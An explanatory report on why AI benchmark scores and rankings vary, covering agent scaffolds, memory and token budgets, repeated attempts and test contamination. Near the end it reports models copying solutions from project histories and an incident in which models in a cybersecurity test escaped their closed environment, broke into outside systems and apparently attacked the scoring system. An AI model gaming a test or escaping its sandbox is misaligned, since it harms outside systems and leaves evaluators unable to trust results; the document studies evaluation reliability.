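Scaffolds can still change which of two leading models comes first. In the Terminus-2 scaffold, CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.5% for GPT-5.4. In the scores the developers published, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% when CAIS ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, so the scaffold explains more than half of the difference between CAIS's Terminus-2 score and OpenAI's published score. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 gained much more from Codex, 12 and 15 points.

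Some other reported effects are even larger. Epoch AI found the differences of up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified mentioned earlier, and it considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on the overall score. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models in several scaffolds. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

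Changes to a scaffold also complicate comparisons over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a significant upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, so a model tested since then may beat one tested earlier partly because of the upgrade.

### The GAIA experiment

Starace (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require steps such as searching the web and reading files. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another had it write a full plan before acting, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

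On the harder questions, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 14 points, or 28 after Starace removed attempts affected by a software defect. About a fifth of Opus's attempts in the two planning scaffolds had failed to finish, mostly because of this defect. The 28-point figure is right if the defect affected attempts at random. If it affected longer attempts more often, the remaining ones were probably easier, which would make 28 too high.

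The tools also differed, with a web browser in the simple scaffold and a web search tool in the two planning scaffolds. The large gap in Opus's scores is between the simple scaffold and the other two, so better search might explain it as well as planning does. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money. A model that can't reason at length before acting may benefit more from a scaffold that makes it plan.

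The smallest gaps are weak evidence that the scaffold affects the score. Each gap is the best score minus the worst, which can't be negative, so random error alone produces a gap. If three equally good scaffolds each had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected gap would be 3.4 points. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones are not far above that.

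### Comparing a scaffold change with a rerun

Liu and Han measured how much scores vary by chance alone. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and repeated many of the runs unchanged. They used two sets of tasks, the 45 that human experts had rated hardest and 447 others.

Tests of four models on the larger set gave twelve pairwise comparisons between scaffolds. In eight of these, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about twenty times as much opening text with every step.

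They also counted how many of the 45 hard tasks changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse between two runs. The last column compares the sets of files that the agent edited, where 1 means identical sets:

| What changed between the runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) | Overlap of edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 0.80 |
| The scaffold | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

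Changing the scaffold affected about as many outcomes as running the same setup again. If a share $f$ of $n$ tasks changes outcome and each change is equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

If 13% of tasks randomly switch between pass and fail when an agent is rerun, the difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points on 45 tasks and 1.3 points on 731. Two runs of the same agent on 45 tasks can therefore differ by 10 points. The three products that Joobandi tested with Opus 4.5 scored within about 2 points of each other, a gap that reruns alone could produce. The 5.6-point gap between the two Claude Code scores is too large for reruns alone to explain.

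Some combinations of model and scaffold did produce large differences. On the 447 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode ended 34 attempts when a reply reached the length limit, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though chance could also explain the increase. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks over two runs, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

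Scaffolds differed much more in cost than in score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, an attempt cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, so each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the scaffolds' costs per attempt were within 10% of each other. A scaffold with a short opening text can still be expensive, because the history grows with every step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, the simplest scaffold, and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens as a result.

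Buyers often can't tell from a benchmark whether a more expensive agent is better. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) compared 34 agents on 48 programming tasks and found that 40% of the differences between pairs were not statistically significant. The top-scoring agent cost $171 to run and scored 14.6 points higher than one that cost $34, but 48 tasks were too few to rule out chance as the reason for the gap.

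### Why the studies disagree

How much the scaffold matters depends partly on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 30,000 attempts by 54 models on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks, where 1 means perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers.

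A scaffold that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking. The ranking changes when a scaffold suits some models better than others. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance from how well particular models and scaffolds fit together, and $n_a$ the number of scaffolds in the test. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is

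$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

If the two variances are equal, a test with one scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has. With four scaffolds, the maximum is 0.8. On Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. When the same benchmarks rank complete systems (a model plus its scaffold), the reliability is at least 0.93.

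These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for agreement on Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from almost 0 to 0.58. The difference between benchmarks is still plausible, because a browsing scaffold has to turn web pages into something the model can use, and models may differ in how well they handle the result, whereas most current models can use a command line.

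Random variation between runs explains part of the remaining disagreement. Liu and Han cite a study by Bjarnason and colleagues in which ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Many published scaffold effects are that small and come from single runs. But random variation can't explain a fall from 68% to 34%, which even on 50 tasks is more than six times the standard deviation expected from chance.

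The largest gaps may come from a poor connection between scaffold and benchmark. Liu and Han describe a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a full one. OpenCode had a similar problem with Qwen3.8-27B, where one missing feature ended dozens of attempts early. Liu and Han compared three coding scaffolds on a well-known programming benchmark. Their result is good evidence that capable, properly connected coding scaffolds give similar scores, but we can infer little from it about a general-purpose scaffold on an unfamiliar type of task.

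It is less clear whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold. Epoch AI thinks they do, and the results for the smaller GPT-5.4 models in the CAIS test fit that view. In the study by Liu and Han, all four comparisons that could not rule out a difference of more than 5 points involved the two Qwen models, the weakest of the four models on the larger set. Opus 5.5's scores there differed by about 2 points at most, but it solved at least 93% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference. Starace predicted that stronger models would have smaller gaps between scaffolds but found no such pattern.

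How well a model does in a particular scaffold may depend more on its training than on its strength. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. This could be why GPT models do better in Codex, though outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained them.

The best guess is a difference of a few points for a strong model in a well-connected scaffold on a familiar coding benchmark. A gap of 20 points or more is a reason to look for a broken connection, a missing tool or a limit that ends runs early.

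### How memory limits change a test

An agent can also fail because its computer runs out of memory. Evaluators usually run each task in a container, a sealed-off part of a machine with its own share of memory and processing power. Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, comes with a recommended share. Anthropic treated this share as a strict limit, so its system shut down a container as soon as it used more. The official leaderboard runs on a service that lets containers exceed their share temporarily.

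Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from a strict limit to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict one, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%.

Tripling the memory from the strict limit cut errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score didn't change by more than chance would explain. Most of the agents whose containers crashed were already on the way to a wrong solution.

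Above three times the recommended amount, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided error had become a solved task, the avoided errors would account for less than half of the gain. The rest probably came from approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions, which takes far less memory.

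A memory limit can therefore favor one model over another, even if both get the same machine. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with several of its own models, but the size of the effect varied. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory, a difference that would matter only in a close comparison.

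Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container shuts down. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended amount. It also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because models respond more slowly when many people use them, but it didn't measure this formally. When a task has a time limit, slower responses mean the agent can take fewer steps.

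### Score against inference budget

Token limits restrict agents in a similar way. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with much larger budgets than usual. They plotted the share of attempts that had produced a correct answer by the time the model had used a given number of tokens. These are the average gains of six models between the usual budget and the larger one. The last column divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled:

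| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

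Per doubling of the budget, TerminalBench scores gained almost as much as FrontierMath scores. Their total gain was small, but the budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference.

Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving relatively early as the budget grew, while later models mostly kept improving. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of the progress between two generations of models, which matters when judging whether a model has dangerous abilities.

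A model that runs out of tokens on a task might still fail with a larger budget, so evaluators have to run the larger budget to find out whether it helps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by several governments' AI institutes, reports that one model used up its token budget on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a hacking benchmark. A much larger budget hardly raised its score.

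Some studies estimate an agent's score at a small budget by taking finished runs and discarding everything after the point where that budget would have run out. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this for two security benchmarks. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but on the other benchmark, which tests analyzing attacks, runs that spent more didn't necessarily do better. This method needs no new runs and compares the same run at different budgets. However, an agent told that its budget was small might work differently, so the method may underestimate scores at small budgets.

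Comparing long runs with short ones is less reliable, because agents tend to use more tokens on tasks they find hard. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that runs with more tokens didn't reliably succeed more often on SWE-bench. That result doesn't show whether a higher token limit would help on any particular task.

A larger budget can also lower an agent's score. The curves of McFadyen and colleagues can't show this, because an attempt keeps its credit once it has produced a correct answer. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) scored the final result instead. In one task, agents estimated the redshift of galaxies, which is used to find their distance. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the mean. Without extra information, more budget lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because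 agents pursued a wrong approach further. With some technical information about the task, more budget raised it from −0.61 to −0.38. With a full description of the method, agents scored 0.75 at every budget. This is a single task, but it shows that the effect of a larger budget can depend on what information the agent is given.

When a token budget counts everything the model reads, the scaffold also affects how much is left for the task. Over 100 steps, rereading the opening text uses 1.66 million tokens in Claude Code and 80,000 in mini-SWE-agent. Under a limit of 2 million, Claude Code would have only 340,000 tokens left for its work.

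### Repeated attempts

Some evaluators let a model try again and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The number of attempts allowed can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has an independent 40% chance of success on each attempt at any task. With one attempt, A leads by 50% to 40%. If one success in five attempts is enough, A still scores 50%, but B scores about 92%. If all five attempts must succeed, B scores about 1%. B may be the more worrying model if an attacker needs to succeed only once, while A is the better choice for a company that needs dependable work.

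Counting the best attempt makes sense only if someone can tell which one is best. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one version told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it. A hacker can often see whether a break-in worked, so feedback is realistic there, but someone asking for medical advice usually can't check each answer.

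Even the version without feedback gave credit if any submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models sometimes replaced a correct answer with a worse one.

Repeating attempts also helps to interpret ties. Snorkel (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks (34.7%) on its Senior SWE-Bench. The three models had only 13 solved tasks in common, and together they solved 55. They may have different strengths, but a single model would also solve somewhat different tasks in a second run, and only reruns can distinguish between these explanations.

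### Why the ranking can depend on the budget

If one model improves faster than another as the token budget grows, their ranking can reverse. Suppose model A scores 50% with a million tokens and gains 3 points with each doubling, while model B scores 40% with a million and gains 6. B catches up after three and a third doublings, at about 10 million tokens. An evaluator who stops at 5 million will rank A first, and one who stops at 20 million will rank B first.

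Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, found crossings like this in four open models answering questions. Two of the models show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Limit (tokens) | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 62.4% | 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 76.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | 63.3% | 48.2% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 67.1% | 70.8% |
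| GPQA Diamond | 1,024 | 40.9% | 27.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | 50.0% | 51.0% |

Llama's leads are statistically significant, but gpt-oss's leads in this table are not. On GSM8K, gpt-oss had a clear lead of at least 12 points by 1,024 tokens, so the reversal there is real. On the other two benchmarks, the data show only that Llama's lead disappeared.

The main cause is probably that some models write more before they answer. Qwen3 32B still had 60% of the GPQA Diamond questions unfinished at 4,096 tokens, so its rank might improve with a higher limit. On the MATH-500 questions that all four models finished, Qwen3 came first. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. Without a tight limit, Gemini 3 Flash used an average of 4,844 tokens per question and Qwen 3.6 Plus used 18,099. Models with shorter reasoning tended to lose less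 accuracy under a tighter limit.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that models sometimes got a question right under a low token limit and wrong under a higher one, even when they finished both answers. They attribute this to overthinking, but unless the models could see their limit, small random variations in the service that ran them are a more likely cause. The limit only cuts off text, and the software always chose the most likely token, so a model that finishes within 512 tokens should write the same answer with a limit of 4,096.

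## How does exposure to test questions distort comparisons between models?

A model's score depends on what it learned before the test, as well as on the scaffold, budget and scoring rules used during it. Much of its training text comes from the internet, where many benchmarks are available, often with their answers. Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions, answers or close copies of them, in training or during the test. It makes the score partly a measure of recall.

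Suppose a model would get 60% of a benchmark's questions right without any exposure. Its training data contained a fifth of the questions, which are no easier than the rest, and it gets 95% of those right. Its score is then

$$0.8\times60\%+0.2\times95\%=67\%$$

If a model's accuracy is $a$ without exposure and $b$ on leaked questions, and a share $q$ of the questions leaked, exposure raises its score by $q(b-a)$. For example, if $a$ is 60%, $b$ is 95% and $q$ is 20%, the score rises from 60% to 67%. A second model with a true accuracy of 64% and no exposure would trail by 3 points, although it is 4 points better. If the same questions had leaked to both models and the second also got 95% of them right, it would score about 70%. The models would then be ranked correctly, and the gap would shrink only from 4 points to 3.2.

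Models rarely have equal exposure to a benchmark's questions. Training data that ends before a benchmark's publication can't contain the published questions. Developers also use different data sources, and a model trained on more public code has probably been trained on more coding benchmark questions. Many developers filter out test questions, but their rules differ. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted a shared sequence of 13 words as contamination, and for GPT-4 it counted a shared sequence of 50 characters.

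*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how much exposure varies among four recent base models. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and the software let it keep writing after its answer. Base models often continue with more questions in the same format. A test item counted as leaked if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the official answer, none of which was in its input. These are the shares of leaked items on five of the 20 benchmarks:

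| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (main set) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order, with their official solutions and a misspelling ("examble") from the original. This is hard to explain unless its training data contained copies of the test.

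### Rephrased and translated copies

Training on reworded test questions can raise a model's score almost as much as training on exact copies. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model reword test questions until a text-overlap check no longer flagged them. They trained older models with 13 billion parameters on the reworded questions. Llama 2 rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, while CodeLlama rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval. Llama 2 still reached 80.9% on MMLU after training on a Chinese translation of the test questions.

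The exposure in these experiments was extreme. The MMLU models trained on the reworded questions 16 times, far more often than a stray copy on a website is likely to appear in training data. But rephrased questions also turn up by accident. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 generated. A developer who trains on another model's output can therefore expose their own model to test questions without copying the benchmark.

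### Practice on the type of task

A developer can also raise a model's score without using any test questions, by training it on similar tasks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show that this can account for large gaps between models, though they don't consider it misconduct.

Researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, which chance could explain. The extra training could also create such gaps, as older models that received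 it beat the same models without it by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K.

Leaked questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead on MMLU, because on two similar tests the lead depended on the question format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the evaluation software compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answer texts. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models were far ahead, even though memorized answers should have helped in both formats.

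Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in math models. In published scores, further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by 27 points on average. The lead almost vanished after every model had practiced on the benchmark's questions and been given the correct answer to only one of them. However, a version that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, a stronger model, kept its advantage. The result shows that the original model could learn the task quickly. It is less clear whether the model already had the ability, since the practice may have taught it to reason better.

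This kind of training is a real advantage for a buyer whose tasks are much like those in the benchmark. But it misleads a researcher who takes the score as a sign of broader ability, unless all models get the same practice before the test.

### Answers found during the test

Agents with web access can look up the answers to test questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). They mainly used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches they could inspect in full. It came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a benchmark drawn from medical entrance exams. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another benchmark, MedQA.

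Leaked answers affected scores less than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues estimate that they inflated scores by up to 4%. On MedMCQA, web search raised Tongyi's accuracy from 72% to 87%, and Tongyi got 97.5% of questions right when it had found the answer online. Leaving out those questions would lower the 87% to about 84%, so most of the gain from searching came on questions where the researchers detected no leaked answer. Their detector does miss some leaks, and it found 83% of them on a benchmark where people checked its work.

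Coding agents may not need the web to find solutions to test questions, because the project files they work on can include a history of later changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from such histories.

This kind of exposure can differ between two runs of the same model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, therefore argue that evaluators should report it for every run, because a benchmark's creators can't rule it out in advance. Cutting off the internet and removing old project histories prevents most of it, and reading the records of a run catches much of the rest. But isolation can fail against a capable agent. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped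 their closed environment and broke into outside systems. OpenAI first said that the models had reached the answer key, while an independent investigation concluded that they had attacked the scoring system.

### How evaluators detect exposure

Developers can search their training data for test questions. Outsiders usually can't, so they have to infer exposure from the model's behavior:

| Method | Needs the training data? | Main weakness |
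|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Yes | Misses rephrased and translated copies |
| Marker strings | Yes, for filtering | Misses copies without the marker |
| Completing test items | No | Misses questions that the model can't recite |
| Probability tests | No, but needs token probabilities | Can confuse predictable text with memorized text |
| Newly written twin tests | No | Can't show what caused a gap |

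Text overlap also produces false alarms. Two different MMLU questions may share the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", and a simple check will match them. Yang and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by retrieving the training items most similar to each test question and having a strong language model compare them with the question. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combined exact, near-duplicate and meaning-based matching to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items. Such checks cover only the data researchers run them on, so if researchers start from an existing model, its earlier training data needs a separate check.

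A marker string, or canary, is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. An outsider can also ask a model to complete the string, and a correct answer suggests that the files were in the model's training data. A model that can't complete the string may still have been trained on the questions, since someone could have posted them elsewhere without it.

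If a model can complete a test question from its first half, that is weak evidence that it has seen the question before, because the second half may be easy to guess. The method in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids this problem by giving the model no part of the item it is supposed to reproduce. However, it counts only word-for-word matches, so a low leak rate doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the test. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough checks, but ERNIE's leak rate was 96% on HumanEval and 6% on HumanEval+, probably because the official solutions differ.

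While they work, agents sometimes reveal what they remember. Terminal-Bench scores agents with tests that are hidden from them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* replicated an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker that looked for agents stating rules found only in those tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. In a task to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges that the hidden test required for all four voices.

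This evidence is limited because a model could guess some of this from the standard vocal ranges in music textbooks, and because an automatic judge did the counting. Stronger evidence comes from the original audit, in which the model kept following a hidden rule after the auditors changed the task to contradict it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with further training, so it probably learned the hidden rules at that later stage.

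Probability tests check whether a model predicts the text of test questions suspiciously well. One such test, Min-K% Prob, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the text was probably in the training data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls such tests "noisy and contested".

A twin test consists of new questions that match an old benchmark in style and difficulty. A model that does much worse on the twin probably benefited from knowing the old questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a twin of GSM8K, called GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the new problems without help from AI, and the researchers matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts.

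The new problems in GSM1k seem about as hard as the old ones in GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Others solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Some models still did up to 8% worse on GSM1k, especially in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test text tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of about 0.6), so memorization is a plausible cause. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 questions in each set, chance alone can produce a 3-point gap for a model with about 80% accuracy.

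MaxxBench applies the idea to coding agents by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE. In the replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are weaker evidence of exposure than the GSM1k results, since both models would also lose points if the changed tasks were harder. Testing a model known not to have trained on DeepSWE would help to separate the two explanations.

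*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a test that compares results across benchmarks to find unusual score increases after a benchmark's release. The test could flag suspicious cases with little effort, but training on similar tasks might produce the same pattern as leaked questions.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of coding ability until several of these problems affected it at once. Its tasks come from public Python projects, and many developers train models on those projects' code and release notes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

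OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In one, the scoring tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. If none of the flawed tasks were solvable, an honest solver could score at most roughly 84% on the full set of 500, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

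Contamination can make tasks with incomplete descriptions solvable, because a model trained on the original fix can recall the missing requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and correctly recalled which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months. Recall on this scale could therefore make it unclear whether models had improved at all.

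OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some fixes or task descriptions. Gemini did so when the prompt contained only a task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have leaked them, so a second model checked the conversations for leaks. The results are good evidence that all three models had some exposure, but they don't show which model's score benefited most, because OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each could recall.

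OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale Labs had designed it to resist contamination, and OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of recall when it questioned models about it. But the best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit. An automated pipeline with human supervision flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human reviewers flagged 34.1%.

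By the human count, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so at least 14 points of an 80.3% score must come from broken ones. Tests that were too lenient could account for about 9 of those points. The other 5 would have to come from tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading descriptions. A model might pass those by guessing well, inferring the requirements from nearby code, or knowing the original fix.

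### How much leaked questions add to a strong model's score

Some researchers doubt that leaks matter much for the best models, which could answer most of the leaked questions anyway. The GSM1k results fit this view, since Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of an inflated GSM8K score. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company filtered the data for its largest model alone, so they suspect that this model could solve new problems just as well as old ones.

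The data on ERNIE point the same way, despite its huge leak rates. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calculates an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moves it from first place to last among the four models. DeepSeek and Hy3 lose only 1.5 and 1.3 points. But the Anti-Hack score assumes that ERNIE couldn't have answered any of the leaked questions without the leak. We can estimate its accuracy on the other questions by dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of questions that didn't leak:

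| Benchmark | Leaked | ERNIE's score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

If the other questions weren't leaked and are equally hard, the leaks added about 1 point on OpenBookQA and 5 on GSM8K. ERNIE led the second-best model, MiMo, by 5.2 points on average, so it might rank first even without the leaks. But the strict matching rule may have missed many leaked questions. If so, the last column is too high. We can't tell from these figures which is true, so neither the original ranking nor the adjusted one is reliable.

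The objection is much weaker for hard tests. When a model's true accuracy is 95%, even a leak of every question can add only 5 points. At a true accuracy of 30%, a leak of one fifth of the questions adds 13 points if the model gets 95% of the leaked questions right. The best models were already close to the ceiling on GSM8K in 2024, so we can infer little from the small gaps there about the effect of leaks on today's hardest benchmarks, or on tests of dangerous abilities, where leaks could lead us to overstate the danger.

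### Private and renewed tests

The best way to protect a test is to keep its questions secret, but testing a commercial model means sending them to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues believed developers don't normally train on such requests, but kept extra questions in reserve in case GSM1k leaked that way.

Even when test questions are kept private, the facts behind them may be public. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test based on published case reports. A model may have learned from those reports and recall the diagnosis without working it out. Similarly, a model asked to predict a discovery can recall it instead if the discovery is in its training data. New math problems may also follow a familiar template. Angulo and colleagues had two people check 41 published evaluations and related documents, and none addressed all the kinds of contamination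 on their list. The two people often disagreed about individual points, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Private tests can also give some developers an advantage. OpenAI, for example, commissioned GDPval, a set of professional tasks written by experts. A company that commissions its own test can study the tasks while it improves its models, but its rivals can't study the private ones. Even if the company never trains on the tasks, it knows which skills they test.

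Repeated access to a hidden test can also inflate a model's score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of the same hidden test as a way for information about it to reach a model without any leaked text. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. A rival allowed only one attempt gets no such boost. Outsiders also can't check a private test for wrong answers, which are common even in carefully made benchmarks.

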